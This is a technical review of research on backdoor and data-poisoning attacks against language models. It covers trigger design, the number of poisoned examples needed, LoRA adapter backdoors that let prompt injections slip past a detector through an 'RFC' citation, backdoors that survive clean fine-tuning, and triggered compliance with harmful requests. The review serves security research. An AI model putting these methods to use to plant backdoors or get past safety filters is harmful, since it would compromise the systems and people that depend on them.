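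After the victim fine-tuned on clean SST-2 data, Kurita and colleagues' strongest method had an ASR of 100%, compared with 4.2% for a model without a backdoor. Clean accuracy was 92.3%, compared with 92.9%. For toxic comments, the ASR was 100%, compared with 7.3%. The attack worked less often on spam, where the ASR was 57.8%, compared with 0.4%, even with 30 trigger words in each message. Kurita and colleagues attribute this to the very strong signals of spam in these emails, such as repeated get-rich-quick schemes. The linear classifier would behave the same way, because the trigger has to outweigh everything else in the text.

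Wan and colleagues attacked models through poisoned training data rather than published weights. Developers of instruction-tuned models collect examples from the public, and an attacker can contribute some. The researchers fine-tuned T5 models of 770 million to 11 billion parameters on ten sentiment and toxicity datasets, using about 500 examples from each. The trigger was "James Bond" and the target was whichever label meant "positive" or "harmless". They tested the models on negative texts from 13 classification datasets that were not used in training.

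With 100 wrongly labelled examples, about 2% of the training data, the three-billion-parameter model misclassified 92.8% of these texts. With 100 correctly labelled examples it misclassified 55.6%, and even with 400 it misclassified only 77.6%. The 92.8% may slightly overstate the attack's success, because the same selection method reached only about 70% in the comparison with random selection, which also used 100 wrongly labelled examples. Results varied between training runs, and the comparison may have used a different model.

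The models learned the backdoor later than the task. After two passes over the data the ASR was 21.4%, and after ten it was 92.8%, while accuracy on clean validation data rose by only 4.5 points. Stopping early would therefore have prevented most of the attack with a small loss of accuracy, but a victim who doesn't know about the backdoor has no reason to accept that loss. Larger models were also easier to poison. The three-billion-parameter model had more than twice the misclassification rate of the 770-million-parameter one. The set-up is ordinary fine-tuning with no mention of adapters, so it presumably updated every weight.

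Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Instructions as Backdoors*, left the texts and labels alone and changed only the instruction that accompanied them. They poisoned as little as 1% of the training data, which they describe as dozens of examples. The results for FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned version of T5, include these (all labels are correct, and the figures are ASR in per cent):

| Trigger | SST-2 | Hate speech | Tweet emotions | Question type |
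|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words in the text | 5.08 | 35.94 | 9.00 | 18.26 |
| "cf" in the instruction | 6.07 | 35.42 | 45.69 | 0.48 |
| Irrelevant sentence as the instruction | 96.20 | 97.92 | 27.58 | 100 |
| New instruction written by ChatGPT | 99.31 | 94.53 | 88.49 | 99.12 |

Clean accuracy on SST-2 was 95.57% with the ChatGPT instruction and 95.61% without poisoning.

Rare words fail here for the same reason they fail in other clean-label attacks. It is less clear why whole instructions succeed under the same constraint. Xu and colleagues conjecture that instruction-tuned models pay more attention to instructions than to the texts. This can't be the full explanation, since placing "cf" inside the instruction had almost no effect on SST-2. Replacing an instruction also changes many words at once, and the model can partly associate each of them with the target label. This may matter more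 than where the words appear.

The hate-speech column needs careful reading because attacks that barely work on SST-2 still score about 35% there. An unpoisoned model would therefore probably give roughly a third of these texts the attacker's target label, but Xu and colleagues don't report an ASR for an unpoisoned model.

*Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ProAttack, which uses the wording of the prompt as the trigger. The attacker puts one phrasing of the question before some training texts from the target class and another phrasing before all the other texts, leaving every label correct. When BERT-base was trained on the full training sets, the attack success rate was 100% on SST-2 and 99.54% on AG News. Clean accuracy on SST-2 was 91.68%, almost the same as the 91.61% of a model trained with a prompt but no poisoned data.

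The paper's results are different with very little data. Its SST-2 tests used 16 examples per class, 32 in all. GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion parameters, reached an ASR of 52.19% with two poisoned examples and 96.16% with six. With six, its clean accuracy was 75.62%, compared with 82.87% for the unpoisoned prompt model. With only 26 clean examples, training can do little to correct the damage to shared weights. The paper states that six poisoned examples give an ASR over 95% on four datasets, including MR, another collection of film reviews, but its results for MR show 63.79% with six and 48.41% with four. On a two-label task, ASRs that low are weak evidence of any backdoor.

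Some surveys classify ProAttack under full fine-tuning and others under PEFT. The experiments support full fine-tuning. The prompts are ordinary words, not trained vectors, and the paper describes training the language model itself, with no adapter. GPT-Neo was trained on a 40 GB card, which is consistent with full fine-tuning because 1.3 billion parameters at 16 bytes each take about 21 GB before activations. Xu and colleagues fully fine-tuned FLAN-T5 and GPT-2 but used LoRA for their Llama 2 models, so only the FLAN-T5 and GPT-2 results belong in this section.

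### Poison count against poisoning rate

Researchers have usually stated the attacker's effort as a poisoning rate, the share of training samples that are poisoned. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the absolute number of poisoned samples matters far more. If the rate mattered most, an attacker would need more poisoned samples for a larger training set, and the biggest models should be the safest.

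The same holds for the linear classifier. Each poisoned example increases w_T and clean examples don't affect it, so adding more clean examples doesn't change how much w_T rises in one pass over the data. This is consistent with the averaged loss, in which the triggered term has weight ρ. If the dataset is ten times larger and the number of poisoned examples stays the same, ρ is a tenth as large, but one pass takes ten times as many steps, so the two effects cancel.

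In their main experiment, Souly and colleagues updated every weight by pretraining models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. They trained 72 models in total, including some extra runs on half or double the usual amount of data, with three random seeds for each combination.

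The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger string. An attack counted as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the output (how unpredictable a text is, token by token) by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, the trigger raised perplexity by over 200 in models of every size by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

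An experiment that used less compute resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German. The attack was similarly successful at poisoning rates between 0.1% and 5% once the model had seen the same number of poisoned examples. But when a batch (the group of examples behind a single update) contained many poisoned examples, the attack needed more of them overall. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data to learn the backdoor. The Adam algorithm could well cause this, because it divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so ten poisoned examples in one batch don't move the weights ten times as far as one.

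In separate, much smaller fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Again, the number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack success rate. They describe ordinary fine-tuning, which implies that all the weights changed, though they don't say so. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's service, whose method is not public and may well be LoRA.

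The backdoor that made GPT-3.5 switch to German needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to exceed an 80% attack success rate (ASR), whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is 5 to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05 to 0.09% of the largest. The learning rate mattered more than the amount of clean data, and raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

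The number of poisoned examples needed is near-constant, but it does grow slightly with dataset size. Souly and colleagues fitted formulas to the fine-tuning results in which the number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size. The formula for GPT-3.5 puts the 80% mark at about 32 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and 37 in a set of 100,000. The real runs needed 50 or more, so the formula underestimates the number and is useful only for estimating how slowly it grows.

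The models produced gibberish, changed language or complied with harmful requests, none of which is classification. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data. A fixed label is simpler to learn than any of these behaviours, so the number of poisoned examples needed seems likely to be nearly constant for classifiers too, but this is an extrapolation. Wan and colleagues' results can't confirm or refute it, because they varied the number of poisoned examples without varying the amount of clean data to match.

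If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples, the poisoning rates in older papers are hard to interpret without the dataset size. A rate of 1% means 10 examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 1,000 examples in a dataset of 100,000. At that rate, an attack that needs 100 examples would fail on the first dataset and have ten times as many as it needs on the second.

### What later training on clean data does

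Kurita and colleagues work out when a victim's clean fine-tuning weakens a backdoor. Let L_P be the loss on triggered texts and L_FT the loss on the victim's clean data. One step of clean training with learning rate η changes the triggered loss by approximately

$$-\eta\,\nabla L_P \cdot \nabla L_{FT}$$

When the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean training loss point in broadly the same direction, their dot product is positive and clean training strengthens the backdoor. When the product is close to zero, clean training leaves the backdoor unchanged, and when it is negative, each clean step undoes part of the backdoor. A rare trigger keeps the product near zero for the trigger's own embedding, but not for the shared weights. Kurita and colleagues therefore added a penalty for a negative product to the attacker's training and initialized the trigger with an embedding typical of the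 target class.

The next table compares this method with plain poisoning, which trains on triggered examples. The victim always fine-tunes on clean SST-2 data, while the attacker may have had only reviews from another source. "Gentle" means a learning rate of 0.00002 and batches of 32, and "harsh" means 0.00005 and batches of 8. A clean model scores 4.2% with the gentle settings and 6.3% with the harsh ones.

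| Attacker's data | Plain, gentle | Plain, harsh | Protected, gentle | Protected, harsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 100 | 39.5 | 100 | 63.1 |
| IMDb (films) | 14.5 | 10.3 | 100 | 52.8 |
| Yelp (businesses) | 100 | 25.5 | 100 | 50.0 |
| Amazon (products) | 100 | 14.7 | 100 | 55.8 |

Even plain poisoning mostly survives gentle fine-tuning. Harsh fine-tuning removes much of the plain poisoning and about half of the protected kind, but it also lowers accuracy, from 92.9% to 90.9% for a clean model.

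Xu and colleagues poisoned FLAN-T5 models on one dataset, then trained them further on another. The ASR stayed above 97% in eight of the twelve combinations. Their claim that it did not decrease significantly in any combination is too strong, because the ASR of the model poisoned on SST-2 fell from 99.31% to 78.90% after training on hate speech.

The Llama results of Souly and colleagues are much better for the defender. When all the poisoned examples came first, the ASR fell to almost zero after 100,000 harmless clean examples, however many poisoned ones there had been. In the Pythia experiments, clean pretraining weakened the backdoor only slowly, at a speed that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. The learning rate for Llama was 0.00005, the same rate at which Kurita's backdoors weakened. This may partly explain the Llama results, but the models and the planted behaviours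 differ too much to be sure.

Clean examples that directly contradict the backdoor probably weaken it faster than other clean examples do. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on 100 German questions with English answers brought the attack success rate (ASR) of the language-switching backdoor below 30%, though this is weak evidence about full fine-tuning if OpenAI's service trains adapters. To write such examples, a defender would have to know or guess the planted behaviour.

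### Cost, side effects and access

Computing requirements limit which models researchers fully fine-tune. Xu and colleagues say they switched to LoRA for Llama 2 because of "computing limitations". Their largest Llama 2 has 70 billion parameters and would need about 1.1 TB of memory to train in full, at 16 bytes per parameter. An attacker who only supplies data doesn't need that memory.

Full fine-tuning can also damage a model's other abilities. Souly and colleagues tested one Llama model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all those without it. Its score on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, dropped from 95% to 75%. A model fine-tuned without any poisoned examples dropped further, to 50%, so the poison was not the cause. Part of the loss occurred because the models had trained on free-form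 answers and had trouble replying with the letter of a multiple-choice option. Each score is also based on only 100 questions. Still, an attacker who wants to publish a convincing general-purpose model has to worry about such losses. The poisoned Pythia model, which had continued its normal pretraining, stayed within about one percentage point of the original on eight tests.

The four classification studies differ most in the access the attacker has. In Wan's experiment, the attacker only contributes examples to a public collection and never sees the victim's model. Kurita's attacker needs a victim who will download weights from a stranger, and has to guess the victim's task, though the attack still worked well enough with reviews of the wrong kind of product. In Souly and colleagues' experiments on Pythia and Llama, the attacker can alter training data, but it is still unknown whether a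 backdoor from pretraining would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

ProAttack and the instruction attacks are harder to activate than attacks triggered by a rare word like "cf", which anyone submitting a review can type. Their trigger is in the prompt, which the company running the classifier normally writes and a customer can't change. The attacker has to control the prompt or get the company to adopt the poisoned wording, which would then affect every review.

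## Attacks that train a small adapter

An adapter attack leaves the base model frozen, so the small added file must store everything learned in training, both the classification task and the association between the trigger and the target label.

### How one small update does two jobs

LoRA adds (α/r)BAx to the output of a frozen matrix. Written out, this update is a sum of r pieces:

$$\frac{\alpha}{r}BAx = \frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} b_i\,(a_i \cdot x)$$

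Here a_i is the i-th row of A and b_i is the i-th column of B. The product a_i · x is a single number, which is large when the input x points in the direction a_i. Each piece of the update adds b_i to the output in proportion to that number, so it links one feature of the input to one change in the output.

The frozen model can already tell whether a review is hostile, a task that takes a whole language model, so the adapter doesn't have to learn it. After a few layers, the model's representation of the text contains a direction for sentiment and also reflects the presence of an odd trigger word such as "cf". One part of the adapter's update can use the sentiment direction to make the correct label word more likely, and another can use the presence of "cf" to make "positive" more likely. When the trigger is absent, the second part adds almost nothing, so clean accuracy doesn't suffer.

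Suppose that, for a complaint, the model's raw score for "negative" is 4 higher than its score for "positive", which makes "positive" about 2% likely. If the trigger adds 9 to the score for "positive", that label leads by 5 and becomes more than 99% likely. Two pieces would be enough for this simplified case. Training doesn't necessarily keep the two jobs in separate pieces, so a real adapter will be less tidy, but it also has far more capacity. A rank-16 adapter on all seven matrices in each layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, has about 18.5 million parameters, little more than 1% of the model.

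### A poisoned filter for prompt injections

In the single-author preprint *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) tested whether a small adapter can hide a backdoor in a security tool. The adapter makes Qwen 2.5 1.5B label each prompt as "injection" or "benign". A prompt injection is text that tries to make a language model drop its instructions and follow someone else's. Developers put such a classifier in front of their applications, and a backdoor would let anyone who knows the trigger get past it.

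The clean training set has 546 prompts, so the adapter has more than 30,000 parameters per prompt. To poison the set, Lelle copied some of the injections, put the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" in front of each copy and labelled the copies "benign". (RFCs are numbered documents that define internet standards.) Lelle kept all the clean examples. Training then ran as usual for 200 updates of 16 examples each, which went through the whole set five or six times. All the experiments ran on a desktop machine with 128 GB of memory.

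Lelle describes an attacker who publishes a finished adapter on a public hub and could change anything about the training. The experiments alter only the data, so the results also apply to a developer who trains an adapter on someone else's examples. However, a set this small is easy to read through, and an injection labelled "benign" is an obvious error.

The attack success rate is measured on the 60 injections in a test set of 116 prompts, so it excludes inputs that already belong to the target class. An answer that contains neither label counts as a success for the attack, which could inflate the rate. Even so, an adapter trained without poison misses only 1 of the 60 injections when the trigger is added. It misses 5 without the trigger, so the trigger alone makes an unpoisoned classifier slightly more likely to answer "injection", and the backdoor has to overcome that effect.

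### From 10 poisoned examples to 25

These are some of Lelle's results for rank-16 adapters, in per cent. Where there are three runs, the ASR and clean accuracy are means.

| Poisoned examples | Runs | ASR | Standard deviation of ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.7 | – | 95.7 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.7 | – | 96.6 |
| 15 | 3 | 31.1 | 8.6 | 94.5 |
| 19 | 3 | 56.1 | 5.5 | 95.4 |
| 21 | 3 | 78.9 | 15.5 | 95.1 |
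| 22 | 3 | 68.9 | 21.7 | 96.8 |
| 23 | 3 | 91.7 | 2.4 | 95.7 |
| 25 | 1 | 100 | – | 95.7 |
| 50 | 1 | 100 | – | 94.8 |

With 10 poisoned examples, the attack success rate (ASR) is the same as with none. With 15 it is 31.1%, and with 25 the attack succeeds on all 60 injections. The increase looked like a sudden jump in the first set of runs, which included no tests between 10 and 25 examples. A finer set shows a steep climb, but chance affects the results considerably, and three runs with 22 examples had a lower average ASR than three with 21.

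Lelle attributes this variation to the choice of injections to copy, since some may be more effective than others for training the backdoor. That is plausible, but the experiments can't establish it because the random seed that selected the injections also set the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training data. Any of the three could have caused the variation.

Clean accuracy stays near 95% throughout. It is 95.7% with no poison and 94.8% with 50 poisoned examples, a difference of one test prompt. The test set is too small to reliably detect a real loss of one or two points, and a user who checked the adapter on the same data could easily miss it too.

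The preprint gives 25 examples as 4.2% of the training data, but 25 added to 546 makes 4.4%. The count is the safer figure to remember, because Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples matters much more than their share. Lelle never varied the amount of clean data, so these experiments don't show whether 25 examples would still be enough among 50,000 clean ones, or whether the attacker would need about 2,300 to keep the same 4.4% share.

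### Which part of the trigger the adapter learned

The trigger contains several words and two numbers, and the training data don't show which of them matter. Lelle expected the adapter to learn a general pattern, such as any technical authority followed by a section number, because a pattern seemed more compact than an exact phrase. To check this, Lelle put 42 different phrases in front of the test injections. The table shows the ASR in per cent for three adapters, trained with 15, 25 and 50 poisoned examples.

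| Phrase before the injection | 15 examples | 25 examples | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 25 | 100 | 100 |
| The trigger with other capitals, spacing or punctuation | 20 | 98 | 100 |
| A different RFC with a section number | 16 | 92 | 96 |
| An RFC without a section number | 11 | 81 | 90 |
| Another standard with a section number | 8 | 20 | 17 |
| A section number alone | 4 | 3 | 5 |
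| Random rare words | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With 50 poisoned examples, citations of RFCs that never appeared in training trigger the backdoor 96% of the time, while similar citations of other standards, such as ISO 27001, trigger it 17% of the time. Removing the section number makes little difference. The adapter learned to respond to "RFC" followed by a number and ignored almost everything else in the phrase.

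A word-counting classifier like the one in the previous section would rely on more of the trigger's words. "Per", "RFC" and "section" occur together in every poisoned example, so each example raises their weights by the same amount. Clean injections that contain "per" or "section" would lower those two weights, which could explain why "RFC" had the strongest effect. Similarly, the training set probably contained no correctly labelled citations of other RFCs, so training didn't penalise the adapter for treating all RFCs alike.

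With 15 poisoned examples, other RFCs work about two-thirds as often as the exact trigger, and with 25 they work nearly as often. Lelle suggests that an adapter first memorises something close to the literal phrase and later learns the simpler feature. But each column describes a single adapter, and the one trained with 20 poisoned examples does not fit this trend, since other RFCs work only half as often as the trigger (26% and 53%).

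The word that an adapter learns to respond to also depends on the base model. Lelle repeated the attack with 25 examples on Meta's small Llama 3.2 1B model, using the same data and trigger. Two of the three adapters learned the backdoor well, and they responded to "per", the first word of the trigger, and not to "RFC". Phrases that began with "per" activated the backdoor 84 to 90% of the time, and all others 6 to 10%. Even the nonsense phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" worked at least 85% of the time, because Llama's first token for "perfunctory" is "per". The trigger in capitals, which begins with a different token, worked at most 8% of the time.

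Training on the same phrase can therefore produce quite different backdoors in different models. On Qwen, the backdoor activates only when a prompt cites an RFC. On Llama, any prompt that opens with a common preposition may activate it, which makes accidental discovery much more likely. Clean accuracy on Llama also fell, from 98.0% without poison to 94.8% with it, although Lelle's figures for the individual adapters average 96.0%. Either way, the loss is two to four test prompts. The third Llama adapter had an ASR of at most 30%, so 25 examples did not reliably implant the backdoor in this model.

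Lelle can't say why the two models came to respond to different words. The rarity of "RFC" and the way each model splits text into tokens may both play a part. A second trigger tested on Qwen was a longer phrase in ordinary English, which claimed that an administrator had authorised an override. With 25 examples its ASR averaged 79.4%, and no single word accounted for it. In one of the adapters, swapping the verb or the code at the end only reduced the ASR from 82% to 78%, but writing the phrase in capitals halved it. Unrelated phrases had almost no effect. Lelle proposes that the model learns to respond to one rare word if the trigger contains one, and otherwise to the whole phrase. This is only a guess, because the second trigger differed from the first in length, vocabulary and meaning.

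### A larger model and a higher rank

Larger models need fewer poisoned examples. On Qwen 2.5 7B, three runs with 5 examples gave a mean ASR of 25.6%, compared with 0% for the smaller model in a single run. The mean rose to 85.0% with 10 examples and 96.1% with 15, compared with 31.1% for the smaller model with 15. Clean accuracy was slightly higher than on the smaller model. The preprint's introduction gives an ASR of 58% from 5 examples, but that is the best of the three runs, and the worst was 3.3%.

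Wan and colleagues fine-tuned T5 models of different sizes and also found the larger ones easier to poison. In Lelle's comparison, though, the adapter grew along with the base model. At the same rank, an adapter for the 7B model has about 40 million parameters, more than twice as many as one for the 1.5B model. The better base model, the bigger adapter or both could explain why the 7B model was easier to poison.

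The experiments on rank suggest that the adapter's own capacity plays some part. All the adapters in this table are for the 1.5B model and had 25 poisoned examples:

| Rank | Runs | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 52.8 | 96.3 |
| 16 | 1 | 100 | 95.7 |
| 32 | 3 | 100 | 95.4 |

The three runs at rank 8 gave ASRs between 51.7% and 55.0%, so chance is unlikely to explain the lower figure. Halving the rank from 16 to 8 had about the same effect as removing six of the 25 poisoned examples, which gave an ASR of 56.1% at rank 16. Rank 8 was still enough for the real task, which needs less capacity or has many more training examples.

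The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of rank. Lelle kept all other settings the same, including α, so the factor α/r fell from 2 at rank 8 to 0.5 at rank 32. The runs also don't show that a low rank prevents the backdoor, because Lelle tried at most 25 poisoned examples at rank 8, and a few more might have raised the ASR to 100%. Developers can use a low rank as a defense only if they do the training themselves, because someone who publishes a poisoned adapter will choose a rank that works.

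### Where in the network the backdoor acts

Each layer of these models has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions in the text, using query, key, value and output matrices. The MLP then processes each position separately, using gate, up and down matrices. LoRA can update all seven matrices, and Lelle used activation patching to find which of them the backdoor depends on.

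For this test, Lelle ran a clean adapter on 30 injections with the trigger and recorded the outputs of one type of matrix in four neighbouring layers. Lelle then ran a poisoned adapter on the same prompts, replacing its outputs at those points with the recorded ones. If the attack stops working, it depended on something in the outputs that were replaced. Lelle repeated this for all 25 groups of four neighbouring layers in the 28-layer model.

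| Replaced outputs | Lowest ASR (%) | Layers where it occurred | Groups of layers with ASR below 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | – | – |
| Value (attention) | 46.7 | 20–23 | 0 of 25 |
| Gate (MLP) | 10.0 | 17–20 | 6 of 25 |
| Down (MLP) | 3.3 | 18–21 | 13 of 25 |

Replacing the down outputs in layers 18 to 21 cut the number of successful attacks from 22 in 30 to 1. The effect was strong from about layer 14 to layer 25, so the evidence points to the MLP blocks in the middle and later part of the network. The sizes of the trained updates support this, since poisoning made the MLP updates 1.9 to 2.9% larger on average and the attention updates only 0.4 to 1.4% larger. But size is a poor guide to the exact matrix. The gate updates grew most, which led Lelle to propose in an earlier version of the preprint that the backdoor ran through them, but the patching results later contradicted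 this. The extra size also wasn't concentrated in one or two directions within each update, so the backdoor isn't a separate part of the update, unlike in the simplified example.

Lelle's claim that the value matrices are causally uninvolved is too strong. Replacing their outputs reduced the successes from 22 to 14 in the most sensitive layers, and the average over all groups was 60.5%. Attention must also take part, because the trigger is at the front of the prompt, the model produces the label at the end, and only attention can carry information between positions. The frozen attention weights may be able to do this without help from the adapter.

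The starting figure of 73.3% is also odd, because the same adapter had succeeded on all 60 test injections. Lelle attributes the lower figure to the smaller sample and random variation, but if the 30 prompts came from those 60, all of them should have worked. Some other detail of the two tests must differ. The comparison between the matrices is still informative, since all three had the same starting point.

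More fundamentally, patching shows which layers carry the wrong answer, but may not show where the adapter stores the association. Because the recorded outputs come from an adapter that is about to answer "injection", inserting them late in the network could override the backdoor even if the weights that detect the trigger are in earlier layers. The experiment also compared only one poisoned adapter with one clean adapter, and only on the 1.5B model.

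### The same association used to tag phishing emails

Defenders can also plant triggers to catch misuse. Pang and colleagues consider criminals who download an open model to write phishing emails. In their system, Paladin, the model's publisher uses LoRA before release to train the model to associate a trigger with a tag, so that any phishing email it writes contains the tag. In the main version, the trigger is the phrase "phishing email" in the request, and the tag is an invisible character after "Dear" or "Subject". An email provider can search a batch of emails for that character in under a second, whereas a language model took five to seven minutes to judge the same batch.

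They trained adapters of rank 32 to 256 for LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3 and Qwen 2.5 in three ways. The first was supervised training on example answers. The second was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely than the rejected one. The third was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes 12 answers to each request and training favours those with higher scores.

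After supervised training, nearly 100% of phishing emails requested with the literal trigger phrase had the tag, and almost no ordinary emails did. But a criminal can imply phishing without using the phrase, for example by asking for an email that gets the reader to click on a link. Pang and colleagues tested such requests too. The ranges below give the percentage of phishing emails detected across the four ranks.

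| Method | LLaMA 2 | LLaMA 3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 0.4–14.3 | 0.8–4.7 | 1.1–8.2 |
| DPO | 44.2–92.1 | 82.3–98.8 | 35.3–42.7 |
| GRPO | 29.2–42.5 | 37.1–54.7 | 29.9–36.4 |
| Asking a language model to judge the email | 81.3 | 81.7 | 43.6 |

Pang and colleagues attribute the collapse to the training method. They argue that supervised training teaches a fixed link between particular words and the tag, while DPO compares whole answers and so picks up more of the meaning. Their training data suggest a simpler reason. The supervised set included requests for phishing emails that avoided the phrase, paired with untagged answers, so the model had been trained to leave such emails untagged. DPO's preference pairs, as the paper describes them, contrast requests containing the trigger with normal requests, so they would not have taught this distinction. GRPO began with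 a short round of the supervised training, and its results mostly fall between those of the other two methods.

The effect of rank fits this reading. On all three models, supervised adapters of rank 32 detected more of the implied requests than those of any higher rank. An adapter with more capacity can follow the literal rule more exactly, including the instruction not to tag phishing requests that lack the phrase.

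It also helps explain why Lelle's trigger was much broader. That training set contained nothing to separate one RFC from another, so any of them worked as a trigger. Contrast examples can narrow a trigger to the literal words, and attackers have used them to do so. Zhao and colleagues describe a LoRA attack by Cao and colleagues (2023) on a model's refusals, in which the poisoned set paired harmful requests with compliance if they contained the trigger and with refusals if they didn't, and paired harmless requests with ordinary answers. The Composite Backdoor Attack sets an even stricter condition, since it puts triggers in several parts of the prompt and activates only if all of them are present.

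The high DPO figures for LLaMA 3 are much less impressive than they look, because a model that tags nearly everything will also tag most phishing emails. In the tests with the literal trigger, these models wrongly tagged more than 80% of ordinary emails.

Pang and colleagues also tried to train for implied requests directly, using supervised training on LLaMA 2. With the invisible character as the tag, detection was 47.6% to 52.3%. Using a slight shift in word choice as the tag instead raised this to 74.8% to 84.5%, but reading that tag means running each email through a language model again, which loses most of the speed. Pang and colleagues claim over 90% detection in all scenarios in the abstract, but only one of the four combinations of trigger and tag in this experiment exceeded 90%, the literal phrase with the invisible character.

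Paladin also has to withstand what a criminal does to the model after downloading it. Detection stayed at 82% or higher against jailbreak prompts, which are written to make a model break its safety rules. Fine-tuning on 250 untagged phishing emails did more damage. It lowered detection with the literal trigger and the invisible tag by more than 30 percentage points, even though the test used only a rank-8 adapter and five passes over the data.

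### Other ways to poison an adapter

Lelle reports knowing of no earlier study dedicated to backdoors in adapters from public hubs. The 2024 survey by Zhao and colleagues describes closely related earlier work by Dong and colleagues (2024), who investigated whether a malicious LoRA adapter can control a language model. In one of their methods, a stronger language model rewrote the poisoned training data, which was meant to keep the adapter good at its job. Another method merged adapters.

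Prompt-tuning gives an attacker even fewer parameters to train than LoRA does. For a model that represents each token with 4,096 numbers, a soft prompt of 20 vectors has 81,920 trainable parameters, about a five-hundredth as many as a rank-16 adapter for a seven-billion-parameter model. The vectors also can't change the model's weights, so they have to alter how the frozen model responds to a trigger elsewhere in the input. According to Zhao and colleagues, Yao and colleagues (2024) first optimised the trigger to activate the backdoor, then trained the prompt for its task. If the frozen model already responds strongly to the trigger, the small prompt presumably has less to learn. The attack works on both soft prompts and prompts made of ordinary words.

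Full fine-tuning can adjust billions of weights to suit both the clean task and the backdoor. An adapter has far fewer, so the gradients of the two tasks can conflict, as they can when a victim fine-tunes a poisoned model on clean data. *A Gradient Control Method for Backdoor Attacks on Parameter-Efficient Tuning* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2023) treats the attack as multitask learning, in which one model trains on several tasks together. According to Zhao and colleagues, the method evens out the size of the gradients across layers, so that a few layers don't do most of the learning, and reduces conflicts in direction between the two tasks' gradients. A common way to reduce such conflicts in multitask learning is to remove from one gradient the component that directly opposes the other.

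An adapter may link the trigger to the target label only weakly if the base model is large and the trainable part is small. Weak-to-strong distillation addresses this problem with a second model. In 2024, Shuai Zhao and colleagues proposed first poisoning a small model, which takes little compute, and then using it as a teacher. While the large model's adapter trains on the poisoned data, it also learns to imitate the teacher, which already links the trigger to the label. Zhao and colleagues say in their survey that this makes the attack more effective.

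Gradient control and distillation both require the attacker to run the training, so they are options for someone who publishes a finished adapter. Someone who only contributes examples to another person's dataset has to rely on the ordinary training loss. Lelle's attack used only this loss and still reached an ASR of 100% with 25 examples. However, those examples had false labels, which make a backdoor much easier to learn.

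## How low-rank training changes the planting and the forgetting of backdoors

In the published experiments, LoRA is somewhat harder than full fine-tuning to poison through training data, and much worse at removing a backdoor from the base model. A small adapter can still learn a backdoor well from enough poisoned examples. Lelle compared adapters only with other adapters, so that result doesn't show whether an adapter learns a backdoor more or less readily than a fully fine-tuned model would from the same data. Removal matters to a developer who trains an adapter on clean data, on top of a base model that someone else has poisoned, and wants the training to make the model forget the backdoor, as full fine-tuning sometimes does.

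### Fewer directions to learn from

Training on one text also changes a model's answers to other texts. A small step of size η on text x changes the output f for another text x′ by roughly

$$-\eta\,K(x,x')\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x)}, \qquad K(x,x')=\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x')$$

The quantity K, the neural tangent kernel, is large when the two texts push the weights in similar directions. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, used it to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning. Take a single layer, and let h be the list of numbers that enters it for x, and h′ the list for x′. In full fine-tuning, the layer contributes h · h′ to the kernel. In LoRA, B starts at zero, so at first only B has a gradient, and its gradient depends on the input only after A has compressed it to r numbers. The contribution becomes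 (Ah) · (Ah′), and therefore

$$K_{\text{LoRA}}(x,x') = K_{\text{full}}(x,x') + h^{\top}\left(A^{\top}A - I\right)h'$$

If the random starting values of A have a variance below 1/n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer, the matrix in brackets is negative semi-definite, so it cannot increase the kernel of a text with itself. The standard software uses a variance of 1/(3n).

Most matrices in BERT-large take 1,024 inputs. At rank 8, AᵀA has eight eigenvalues near 1/3 and 1,016 equal to zero, so the bracketed matrix has eight near −2/3 and 1,016 equal to −1. (The printed theorem mistakenly gives the eigenvalues of AᵀA as those of the difference, but this doesn't affect the conclusion.) An eigenvalue of −1 cancels the full kernel, so the layer's update can't use that direction of the input. Adding a trigger to a text changes h in some direction. Full fine-tuning can use the whole change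 to tell triggered texts from clean ones, while a rank-8 update can initially use only eight directions, which on average contain less than 1% of the change's squared length. Liang and colleagues conclude that LoRA leaves less room for a backdoor.

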